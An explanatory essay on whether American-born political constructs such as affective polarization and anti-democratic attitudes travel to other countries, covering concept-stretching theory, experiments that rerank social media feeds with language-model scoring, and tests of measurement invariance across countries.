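# Do political constructs travel when AI systems optimize them across countries?

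## What is a political construct, and why might it not fit another country?

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do. Intelligence and trust in government are both constructs. Political science depends on constructs because much of what political scientists want to compare across countries can only be observed indirectly, through evidence such as votes, interview answers, and insulting comments on news stories.

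Researchers have recently built AI systems that target two political constructs, ranking social media posts to reduce affective polarization and exposure to anti-democratic attitudes. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warm feelings toward their own political side and their cold feelings toward the others. The cold side of this gap is called partisan animosity and covers negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour toward a political out-group. Affective polarization differs from issue polarization, which is disagreement about policies and values, because people can disagree about issues and still like each other. Anti-democratic attitudes are an unwillingness to respect democratic rules and opponents.

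Social media platforms operate almost everywhere, but political scientists developed both constructs mostly in the United States, where two parties dominate. It is an open question how much that setting shaped the definitions and survey questions.

### From an idea to a number

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe how researchers turn a loose idea into scores in a data set. Researchers start with a background concept, which is the full range of meanings a word has acquired. They choose among those meanings and commit to an explicit definition, which Adcock and Collier call the systematized concept. From that definition they devise indicators, meaning any procedures for scoring cases, and use them to produce scores. Researchers also work backwards, when odd scores lead them to repair an indicator or even the definition.

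For affective polarization, the background concept is the common feeling that a country has split into camps that strongly dislike each other. The definition narrows this to the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other party. The usual indicator is a pair of survey questions called feeling thermometers, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researcher subtracts the other party's rating from the rating of the person's own party. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) report that in 1980 American party supporters gave their own party 72 on average and the other party about 46.5, which makes the score for that year about 25.5.

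Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores can be interpreted in terms of the concept's definition. They treat disputes over the definition itself separately. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the dominant party lost a presidential election and handed over power. A critic could challenge the measurement by arguing that the index doesn't capture its makers' own definition of democracy. If the critic instead thinks the definition is bad, better data won't settle the disagreement.

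Both arguments come up when researchers study affective polarization abroad. The first is about whether a gap between two sides is the right definition for a country with seven parties. The second is about whether a 25-point gap in Osaka reflects the same feeling as a 25-point gap in Ohio. Adcock and Collier warn against assuming that it does, because the same score can mean different things in different contexts. Evidence that a measure works in one place does not establish that it works in another, so researchers have developed statistical tests of comparability.

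### An American measurement

American scholars were debating whether voters' policy preferences had moved apart when Iyengar and his two co-authors proposed a different measure of polarization. Social psychologists had found that people favour their own group and rate outsiders lower even when the grouping is trivial, such as a shared tendency to overestimate the number of dots in a picture. If a party is a group in this sense, dislike of the other party is a better sign of polarization than disagreement over a policy such as health insurance.

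Their main evidence came from the American National Election Studies, a survey series that goes back to 1948. People's ratings of their own party had held steady at around 70 for three decades, while their ratings of the other party had fallen by some 15 points since 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. For comparison, Protestants rated Catholics at 66, and Republicans rated gay men and lesbians at 42. Policy views were only modestly associated with the dislike of the other party, and the association did not grow notably stronger over time.

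The thermometer is sensitive to small changes in wording. Interviewers asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and about the "Democratic Party" and the "Republican Party" from 1978, using both versions in 1980 and 1982. The gap was about six points wider when the question named the parties instead of the people. Iyengar and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell whether respondents had ordinary voters or party leaders in mind.

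The same article also applied the construct to Britain, but it included only Labour and Conservative supporters, so the comparison kept the two-party structure of the American case. In 1960, 5 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats said they would be displeased if a child married a supporter of the other party, compared with 12 percent of Conservatives and 3 percent of Labour supporters. In 2008, 27 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats said they would be upset, compared with 10 percent of Conservatives and 19 percent of Labour supporters. Between the two surveys, the question was reworded and interviews moved from in person to online. The real American increase may therefore be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, but the changes in method are unlikely to account for all of it.

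The British figures are harder to interpret. Iyengar and colleagues point out that party loyalty in Britain expressed class as well as politics. A Conservative father who dreaded a Labour son-in-law in 1960 may have been dreading a working-class one. If so, near-identical questions measured partly different feelings in the two countries, even though both are old democracies that share a language.

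No single instrument measures anti-democratic attitudes as simply as the feeling thermometer measures affective polarization, and the AI systems that target these attitudes rely on a set of eight survey variables. For example, a voter who would let the governing party close polling stations in opposition districts holds an anti-democratic attitude. This example assumes that the country has elections, an opposition and a rule against closing the stations. Affective polarization cannot stand in for anti-democratic attitudes either. Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, point to some evidence that it does not strongly predict them.

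### Stretching a concept, and loosening one

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, used the term "travelling problem" for the general difficulty of applying political concepts to new countries. Political scientists had begun to compare countries worldwide using a vocabulary that grew out of Western experience. The easy way to cover more countries was to make the terms vaguer, which Sartori called "conceptual stretching".

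His remedy rests on a distinction from elementary logic between a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, the set of properties a thing must have to qualify. A scholar can legitimately cover more cases by openly removing properties one at a time, which makes the term more general while keeping the remaining properties precise. Stretching happens when the scholar covers more cases by blurring the properties instead, until nobody can say what the term excludes.

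Sartori described the legitimate way to extend a concept to more countries as a ladder of abstraction. One of his examples, taken from the sociologist Neil Smelser, compares terms for the people who carry out a ruler's business. "Civil service" applies only to societies with a modern state, "administration" applies to more societies, and "staff" applies to any. As Mair (2008) puts it, scholars have to lighten a concept if they want it to travel farther.

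Researchers have moved affective polarization up this ladder with little discussion. Iyengar and co-authors (2019) quote a definition in which the dislike is between "people identifying as Republicans or Democrats", which, taken literally, applies only to the United States. *Country-level instability is related to a stronger perceived climate of polarization* (2026), which covers 44 countries, defines it as animosity, distrust and avoidance between "political groups", and so no longer mentions parties at all. Sartori used "group" as an example of an empty universal, because the theorists who built on it had never said what was not a group. The 44-country study's own measure is more specific. It concerns "major voter groups", though that wording fits best in countries where voting has consequences.

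Sartori also doubted that measurement would fix a vague concept. "Concept formation stands prior to quantification", he wrote. Researchers can compare how much of something two countries have only after establishing that both have it. Interviewers can collect thermometer readings wherever people will answer, but the readings alone don't show whether both countries have the thing being measured.

Applied rigidly, though, his rule can strip a concept of every defining attribute. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, imagine six cases and six attributes. Each case has five of the attributes and lacks a different one. Any two cases share four attributes, so the group clearly has what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. But a researcher who starts with case A, adds the others one at a time and removes any attribute the new case lacks will have none left after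 the sixth, and may abandon a useful category.

Collier and Mahon would let the members of a category share most features without sharing all. Some categories have a full central example with partial versions around it. "Mother" and "democracy" both work this way. A birth mother and a stepmother each have part of what people associate with the word "mother". Similarly, scholars who call a country with competitive elections and little else an "electoral democracy" cover more cases by adding an adjective, but claim less about each. Collier and Mahon acknowledge that, with this flexibility, scholars still argue about which cases are truly democratic.

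Affective polarization seems to fit this pattern fairly well. The full American version combines warmth toward one's own party with coldness toward a single rival, and the coldness extends to private matters such as marriage. A voter elsewhere might detest one party without feeling warm toward any other. Calling that "partisan animosity" rather than "affective polarization" claims less and applies to more people.

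Even when cases share a word, however, their scores may not be comparable, as the six imaginary cases show. Suppose researchers draw up a checklist from case A's five attributes and apply it to the other five cases. Case A scores five out of five. Every other case scores four, because the checklist omits the attribute that A lacks. All six cases have the same number of attributes, but A scores highest because the researchers started with it.

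### How a construct fails to travel

When people say that a concept "does not travel", they may mean that what it describes does not exist in the new country, that it exists there in another form, or that it exists in the same form but the questions measure it differently. It is useful to know which they mean because each problem needs a different fix.

Sartori's example of an absent construct is a civil service in a stateless society. For affective polarization, the nearest equivalent is a country without rival parties. The index that comparative researchers use needs at least two identifiable parties and weights them by vote share, so it is not easy to adapt to authoritarian states that lack them, as Falkenberg and colleagues note. Translating the questionnaire more carefully will not help. People in such a state may still loathe the regime's supporters or its critics. Whether a researcher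 should call affective polarization absent there or say it takes a different form depends on how abstract the definition is on Sartori's ladder.

When a construct takes a different form in another country, researchers need a different indicator to measure it. Adcock and Collier cite a 1969 study of political participation in five countries, in which Nie, Powell and Prewitt counted party membership in four of them. Party membership means something else in the United States, so there they counted work in election campaigns. Political hostility may also follow a different dividing line in another country. Falkenberg and colleagues mention the opposition between establishment and anti-establishment, which surveys miss when they ask people only to place themselves between left and right. Researchers need to justify each substitute indicator, because someone free to choose a new one for every country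 can make almost any two countries look alike.

Sometimes a feeling exists in the same form in another country, but survey answers don't measure it comparably. Some populations favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. People who live under authoritarian governments may hide their views from an interviewer. Vague wording can also distort answers more in some countries than in others. Falkenberg and colleagues report that, among 40 democracies, the United States is the only one where affective polarization toward party leaders significantly exceeds that toward members of the other party. A thermometer question that doesn't specify leaders or members could therefore raise the American score relative to other countries' scores.

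A narrow thermometer gap might come from mild feelings, from strong feelings about something other than parties, or from a population that avoids extreme answers, and the gap alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### How American the evidence is

Falkenberg and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic work, for English-language papers up to December 2023 that used the term "political polarization" in the title or abstract. They found 2,341. Of the 1,309 that name at least one country, 650 (49.7 percent) name the United States. China is next with 60, followed by Brazil with 59. China's count includes papers on Covid-19, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

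*Nature Communications* published the final version of the review, *Toward an integrated and globally equitable understanding of political polarization* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. Its abstract says that nearly half of all studies focus on the United States. This claim is a little stronger than the 2023 count supports, since 650 papers are half of those that name a country but only 28 percent of the whole. Many of the remaining papers also deal with the United States without naming it, which is rare in research on other countries. Counting them would raise the share, while including papers in Portuguese or Korean, which the search left out, would lower it. The field has also grown quickly. *The problem with polarization research in an age of extremism* (2026) reports 13,387 results for the term in another index, Web of Science, by October 2025, more than 60 percent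 of them from 2020 or later. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the United States' lead of more than ten to one over the second country is unlikely to be an accident of the search.

*Disentangling the Three Facets of Mass Ideological Polarization* (2026), a study of 78 societies, finds that most research distinguishing several dimensions of issue polarization concerns the United States, and that little is known about the Global South.

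The imbalance would matter less if the United States were typical, and on one measure it is. Estimates from surveys of citizens in 53 countries put its level of affective polarization in the middle, below Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya and above Japan and the Netherlands. But among 12 OECD countries, it had the largest increase over four decades. And when country experts judge whether a society has divided into mutually antagonistic camps, they rate the United States among the most polarized democracies, alongside Brazil, Mexico and India. Falkenberg and colleagues say it is not obvious how to reconcile the experts' ratings with the moderate survey scores. Many countries in Africa and Asia have no survey scores to compare.

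## How do AI systems optimize affective polarization and anti-democratic attitudes?

When someone opens a social media app, a ranking algorithm scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the feed. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues write in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that on large platforms the score rests mainly on predictions of what the user will do, such as liking, answering or sharing a post. Platforms also use user surveys and models that catch posts breaking their rules. An algorithm's objective function is the quantity it tries to raise or lower. To reduce hostility between parties directly, a platform would need to include a measure of that hostility in its objective function, because clicks and likes don't measure it.

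*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposed ranking posts with societal objective functions. A societal objective function is a ranking goal made by turning a social science construct into instructions that a large language model uses to score posts. Social scientists have long written survey questions and rating instructions precise enough for a stranger to apply, and a language model can follow the same instructions.

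Bernstein and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, summarize the method in four steps. The developer picks a construct that captures something society values, turns its survey or rating instructions into an automated model, compares the model's ratings with trained people's ratings, and builds the model into the feed. The method has no step for checking whether the construct holds among the people who will use the feed.

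### The eight variables

Jia and colleagues took their construct from a megastudy, an experiment that tests many treatments at once. Jan Voelkel and colleagues had tested 25 treatments on 32,059 Americans, hoping to make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other and more committed to democratic rules. They measured eight outcomes, all of which Jia and colleagues adopted under the name "anti-democratic attitudes".

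| Variable | Meaning | Example of a survey question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | How warm or cold do you feel toward Democrats (or Republicans)? |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Should your party reject the result of an election it loses? |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other party's supporters | Would violence by your side be justified if the other party won more races next time? |
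| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to elect one's own candidates | Would you vote for your party's candidate if that candidate said the party should not accept defeat? |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to cooperation between the parties | Would you like Democratic and Republican representatives to work together? |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful? |
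| Social distance | Reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters | How comfortable are you having close friends from the other party? |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism about facts that favour the other party's worldview | Was Joe Biden (or Donald Trump) lawfully elected? |

Dislike of the opposing party, which is one half of affective polarization, is the first of the construct's eight variables. Only three of the variables concern the rules of democracy: support for undemocratic practices, for partisan violence and for undemocratic candidates. The remaining four concern cooperation, trust, personal contact and facts.

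### From a survey to a ranked feed

The megastudy's questions measure people, but ranking a feed requires a score for each post, so Jia and colleagues rated each post by how far it would promote each attitude in its readers. Two members of the team wrote a codebook (a set of rating instructions) with a three-point scale for every variable, where 1 means no sign of it, 2 some and 3 a strong presence. For partisan animosity, a post got a 1 if it contained neither partisan name-calling nor "emotion or exaggeration", a 2 if it contained one of them and a 3 if it contained both. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

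The two raters scored 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023 and agreed closely. The team then rewrote the codebook as eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Each prompt defines one variable, lists the cues and asks for a rating with a reason. To build the feed, the system sorts posts by their total rating, with the highest at the bottom.

Consider an invented post: "Radical Democrats are wrecking our schools, and any Republican who votes for their budget is a traitor!" It contains name-calling and exaggeration, but no threat and no attack on elections, courts or the press. Applying the prompts by hand gives roughly these scores:

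| Variable | How the prompt applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Name-calling and exaggeration are both present | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | No such support, but name-calling or emotion is enough for a 2 | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | No such support, but the same rule applies | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | No such support, and no rule for name-calling alone, so 1 is the natural reading | 1 |
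| Opposition to bipartisanship | Name-calling and exaggeration are both present | 3 |
| Social distrust | Name-calling and exaggeration are both present | 3 |
| Social distance | Words that spread distrust, but no damaging event such as a mass shooting | 2 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | A one-sided stance on a controversial issue, with exaggeration | 3 |
| Total | | 19 |

The post scores 19 out of 24 even though it doesn't oppose any democratic rule. Emotion or exaggeration is a cue in all eight prompts, and name-calling is a cue in six, so one angry sentence raises the score on variables that have little to do with its content.

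A calm post might say, "The governor should ignore the court's ruling on the new election map." Defying courts is one of the undemocratic practices in the megastudy's questions. But the prompt for that variable awards a 3 only when support for the practice comes with both name-calling and emotion, and it has no rule for support alone. Even if GPT-4 gave the post a 3 there, and a 2 for taking sides on a controversial issue, the total would be about 11, and the post would appear well above the rude complaint about a budget. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice.

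### Three studies of a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues surveyed 1,380 American partisans, most of whom had first read 60 political posts on a mock website called PolitiFeed. The order or selection of posts depended on the participant's group, and one group read no feed. This first study used the human ratings to test whether the idea worked before automating it.

Participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that higher numbers meant more animosity. Animosity was about five points lower after the feed that downranked high-scoring posts than after a feed sorted by engagement, a small effect by the usual conventions (d = .25). Replacing high-scoring posts with better ones reduced animosity nearly as much (d = .20). Blurring high-scoring posts behind a content warning had no clear effect overall, and it made participants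 more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech. The difference between the downranked and engagement feeds came mainly from people with weak party attachments.

The seven groups give 21 pairs to compare, and the reported significance levels match tests that don't correct for the number of comparisons. This made it important to repeat the experiment. Before doing so, the team checked whether GPT-4 could replace the human raters. On 200 held-out posts, GPT-4's total scores and the human raters' had a rank correlation of .75, where 1 would mean an identical order. The third study gave 558 new participants either an engagement feed or a feed downranked by human or GPT-4 scores. The GPT-4 version again lowered animosity relative to the engagement feed (d = .25).

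Short accounts of this work tend to omit other results in the same article that change how much it shows. The first study measured only two of the eight attitudes in participants, animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and none of the feeds had a significant effect on the latter. Jia and colleagues note that earlier work had found support for undemocratic practices harder to shift than animosity, and they left it out of the third study.

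The test posts also contained almost nothing explicitly undemocratic. Human raters gave 99 percent of them a 1 on each of two measures, support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates. GPT-4 disagreed with the raters about undemocratic practices on more than a quarter of the posts, perhaps because name-calling alone is enough for a 2 under its prompt. The correlation of .75 is good evidence that GPT-4 can recognize partisan hostility in American posts, but very weak evidence that it can recognize opposition to democracy, because the test set had so little of it.

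A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and needs no AI, did as well as the downranked one, and participants' animosity scores differed by less than a fifth of a point between the two. Participants who read no feed had the lowest animosity, about eight points below the engagement group. The downranked feed seems to have avoided some of the harm done by the engagement feed, rather than making people friendlier than they were before. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger and that platforms could consider chronological order.

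A chronological feed may still not reduce affective polarization in ordinary use. Researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, gave users one during the 2020 American election and found little evidence that affective polarization changed. Jia and colleagues suggest that their own effects were larger because they measured immediate reactions to an entirely political feed. They cite estimates that political posts make up about 6 percent of what people see on Twitter and 2 percent on Facebook.

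### An experiment on real feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the approach on people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter. They wrote a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it, so they didn't need X's cooperation. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

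The system first picks out political posts, defined broadly to include posts about officials, activists, social issues and news. GPT-3.5 then answers eight yes-or-no questions about each post, one per variable, such as whether the post expresses partisan animosity. A post with at least four yeses counts as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", and the system moves it down. The more yeses a post has, the further it drops.

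The threshold counts every variable equally. Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together. Those four are enough to demote a post that contains nothing about democratic rules. Support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and support for undemocratic candidates also tend to occur together, but a post that expressed only those three would not be demoted.

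The team recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 of them completed the ten-day experiment. The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it showed some participants 91 percent fewer of the targeted posts and others 23 percent more, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Before the intervention, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

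On the feeling thermometer, participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party's supporters than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so either true effect could be close to zero. But the effects reversed when the experiments changed exposure in opposite directions, and survey questions inside the feed produced similar results, which makes a fluke less likely. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

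The researchers also surveyed participants on the other seven attitudes. After correction for the number of tests, none had changed significantly. The title in *Science* fits these results better than the original, because it mentions partisan animosity and leaves out anti-democratic attitudes.

Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Jia, who also worked on this study, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts instead of removing them because removal could raise concerns about censorship.

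### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 American users, whom the team had randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal ranking.

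None of the five rankers scores the eight variables. *Uprank Bridging* raises posts and comments that classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, rate highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also ranks insults and moral outrage lower. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value. This is a form of bridging, which means favouring content that people who usually disagree both rate well. *Add News* inserts stories from 95 news outlets chosen for reliability and political balance.

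Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had statistically significant effects individually, though the estimates for the other three were in the same direction. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy across party lines, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, and users' ratings of their experiences on the platforms got slightly worse.

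The 1.5 degrees reported by Stray and colleagues is a change in the gap between users' ratings of the two parties. They describe it as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues reported in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measures only warmth toward the other party. Users of the new rankers became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The cooling accounts for part of the 1.5 degrees, and it lowers affective polarization without lowering partisan animosity.

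The effect is small, but it comes from months of ordinary use instead of one sitting with a mock website. A platform could also apply such a ranker to all its users. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect in that case, because their extension couldn't reach phones and because people who post might adapt to the new ranking, but their experiment could not test this. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across rankers.

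### Scoring posts and surveying people

In all these experiments, the AI system scores posts, and a survey then measures the attitudes readers hold. Jia and colleagues' codebook concerns the attitudes a post would promote in its readers, while the prompts in the X experiment concern the attitudes a post expresses. Even if a model identified hostile posts perfectly, the new ranking might not change anyone's feelings. It might also change them despite frequent labeling errors, if the model happened to demote the right posts.

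The correlation of .75 shows that a model and two trained people rate posts similarly, and the two-degree change shows that reordering posts affects how readers feel. A platform that used such a system in another country would need new evidence of both from that country.

The experiments have established little about democracy. The systems built on the eight variables score posts on all eight, but partisan animosity is the only one they have reliably changed in people, and changing it does not necessarily change support for elections or courts.

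### Where the United States enters

American assumptions and American data enter at almost every stage:

- Voelkel and colleagues measured the eight variables in American partisans. Opposition to bipartisanship presupposes two parties by its name alone, and whether the other seven fit elsewhere is an open question.
- Piccardi and colleagues trained their filter for political posts on English-language posts. To find them, they started from followers of members of the US Congress and collected posts from the accounts those people followed.
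- The eight prompts name no party. They refer to "opposing partisans" and "the opponent party" and leave the language model to work out who is opposing whom. Two rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are openly American. The prompt for Diverse Approval concerns what average Republicans and Democrats would value. The prompt for Challenging Stereotypes asks for a post's view of Donald Trump and gives Texas outproducing California in solar energy as an example of a surprise.
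- Two members of a research team at American universities supplied the human ratings that Jia and colleagues used to judge GPT-4.
- All the participants lived in the United States. Jia and colleagues excluded independents who leaned toward neither party, and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Stray and colleagues admitted independents but asked which of the two parties they felt closer to, with no third option.
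- The outcome questions ask about Republicans and Democrats, so they assume that each person has one party and one rival.

Some of these features are harder to change than others. Replacing party names in a prompt takes minutes. The two rankers that use Jigsaw's classifiers don't mention parties, though they would still need to work in other languages. Changing the outcome measure is harder where there are more than two parties.

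Most of the researchers acknowledge that results or values may differ across countries and cultures. Jia and colleagues write that "results may vary for U.S. non-partisans and participants based in other countries". Piccardi and colleagues call for research on "the efficacy of feed reranking across different platforms and cultural settings". Bernstein and colleagues ask how to handle "cultural and ethnic differences in these values within and across societies". In Stanford HAI's summary of their commentary, *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), they also raise the possibility that an autocratic society could impose its values through a global platform. They propose starting by making an algorithm's values explicit so that people can debate them. Stray and colleagues describe their rankers as a scalable option for reducing polarization, but their discussion does not address whether the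 results would hold outside the United States.

### Has any platform adopted one?

The experiments on real feeds used browser extensions, and in 2026 Stray and colleagues still described adoption by a platform as a possibility. The most similar systems in actual use are bridging systems. X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections and context to posts, favours notes found helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments. Facebook also tried to demote posts that its users considered "bad for the world", an aim similar to that of a societal objective function, but cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

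## How do researchers test whether a survey measure is comparable across countries?

Suppose people in one country average 3.8 on a scale of hostility toward other parties, and people in another average 3.0. The first population may be more hostile, or its version of the survey may use a milder word for "dislike". To judge whether the averages are comparable, survey researchers ask several questions about the same attitude and check whether the answers are related to one another in the same way in each country. A measure has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way in every group compared.

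### The measurement model

Researchers usually treat an attitude as a hidden quantity that influences the answers to several questions. For each question they assume:

*answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error*

The loading is how many points the answer moves when the attitude moves by one point. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone whose attitude is zero. The error is everything else that affected the answer, such as a misread word, and it averages to zero across many people. The test checks whether the intercept and the loading differ between countries.

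Suppose two countries have the same average attitude, 3, and the same loading, 1. In the first country the intercept is 0, so the average answer is 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.0. In the second the intercept is 0.8, so the average answer is 3.8. The survey shows a difference of 0.8 even though the average attitudes are the same. Interviewing more people doesn't remove this difference, because the intercept shifts everyone's answer. Researchers call it differential item functioning when people with the same attitude but from different groups tend to answer a question differently.

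Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the loading is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, a two-point increase in hostility raises the answer by two points in the first country and one point in the second. A researcher studying how hostility rises with age would find half the true effect in the second country.

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes the levels of invariance that researchers usually test and the comparisons each level permits.

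| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which attitude | Only the structure, not the strength of associations or the averages |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Associations with other variables, as covariances or unstandardized regression coefficients |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Associations and average attitudes |

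The level of comparability a researcher needs depends on the claim. The experiment on X compared groups of Americans with each other, so any intercept particular to Americans cancels out of the result. A researcher could repeat the experiment in Brazil and find out whether the ranking had an effect there without showing that Brazilians and Americans use the scale alike. Claiming that the effect was larger in Brazil would require equal loadings, and claiming that Brazilians were more hostile to begin with would require equal intercepts as well.

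The thermometer gap between parties is partly protected in the same way. If people in one country rate every party ten degrees higher out of politeness, the gap stays the same. But if they avoid the ends of the scale, the gap shrinks. Suppose people in two countries feel 70 degrees toward their own party and 30 toward its rival. In the first country, they report those numbers, and the gap is 40. In the second, the intercept is 25 and the loading is 0.5, so they report 60 and 40, and the gap is 20.

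A researcher with only one question per party cannot test whether the measure is comparable across countries, because invariance tests compare questions with one another. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) repeats an earlier warning that researchers with a single question have to assume comparability.

### Running the test

The most common test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits the measurement model to all the countries at once, three times. The first version requires only the same structure in every country, the second adds equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. Each later version is nested in the one before, meaning it adds restrictions to the same model, so it can't fit the data better. The researcher checks how much worse it fits.

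Suppose a survey asks three questions, all with a loading of 1, and the average attitude is 3 in both countries. In the first country every intercept is 0, so the average answers are 3, 3 and 3. In the second, the first question has an intercept of 0.8, so the averages are 3.8, 3 and 3. The scalar version assumes the intercepts are the same in both countries, so a single average attitude has to account for all three answers in the second country, and no single number fits 3.8, 3 and 3. The model fits worse as a result, and the researcher can trace the problem to the first question.

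Researchers used to judge a drop in fit with a chi-square significance test. In samples of many thousands, this test flags differences too small to matter, so most researchers now look at changes in fit indices. When a model fits well, the comparative fit index (CFI) is close to 1 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is close to 0. Researchers commonly want a CFI of at least .90 or .95, and .05 is a common ceiling for the RMSEA. In the supplement to his article, Sokolov gives the usual rule for samples above 300, which comes from a 2007 paper by Fang Fang Chen. A restriction fails if it both lowers the CFI by more than .01 and raises the RMSEA by more than .015. For configural invariance, researchers want an acceptable fit and a standardized loading of at least .3 or .4 for every question.

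Survey measures rarely meet the full standard. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review suggesting that only a very small share of comparative studies, especially in sociology and political science, tested whether their measures were comparable. They add that such testing has since become much more common. In psychology, *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that researchers seldom run the tests and describe them poorly, and that measures often fail them.

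### Biases that a test cannot detect

If all three questions in the example instead had an intercept of 0.8 in the second country, the average answer to each would be 3.8 there. The scalar model would fit these averages perfectly, with an average attitude of 3.8, so the measure would pass and the researcher would report a difference in attitudes that doesn't exist.

The test detects questions whose answers differ across countries in a way that doesn't match the other questions. It can't detect a bias that shifts the answers to every question in the same direction and in proportion to each question's loading, because that looks exactly like a real difference in attitude. Fear of the interviewer could cause such a bias if people understate their dislike of the ruling party on every question. A habit of agreeing with every statement could also cause it.

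The test also covers only the questions in the survey. A questionnaire about parties could pass in a country where the worst hostility is between regions or religions. Equal loadings also don't show that an attitude matters in a given country. People in two countries might answer three questions about parties in the same pattern even though, in one of them, hardly anyone votes or chooses friends based on those attitudes. Researchers would need evidence about behaviour to detect that difference.

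Leitgöb and colleagues nevertheless write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, objects that statistics in the social sciences give probabilities, not guarantees. Bratt also tried an invariance test on measures already known to be incomparable across countries, and concluded that passing the test does not guarantee equivalence.

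### Repairing a measure that fails

The oldest repair, partial invariance, keeps loadings and intercepts equal across countries for the questions that behave alike and lets them differ for the rest. The usual rule requires at least two questions with the same loading and intercept in every country, though simulation studies have disagreed about whether two are enough. In the example with averages of 3.8, 3 and 3, the researcher lets the first question differ, and the other two correctly show an average attitude of 3. But if two of the three questions had the 0.8 bias, the averages would be 3.8, 3.8 and 3, and the researcher might let the third question differ even though it is the only accurate one. The repair therefore relies on the questions that agree being unbiased.

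Checking each question by hand is impractical with fifty countries, so the alignment method automates the work. It starts from the configural model and then sets each country's average and spread so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly match, leaving a few large mismatches. Its developers suggested that it would normally work if fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, and later found cases where it worked with half of them differing. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the method always selects the pattern with the fewest differences, so the percentage matters less than whether that pattern is the true one.

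Approximate Bayesian invariance requires loadings and intercepts to be nearly equal across countries, rather than exactly equal. The researcher states in a prior how much they are likely to differ, then updates it with the data. With a prior variance of 0.01, for example, the researcher expects 95 percent of the differences to lie within about 0.2 of zero. The method works well when a measure has many small differences that cancel out, but badly when a few countries differ a lot, because it pulls their values toward the average and distorts the other countries' values.

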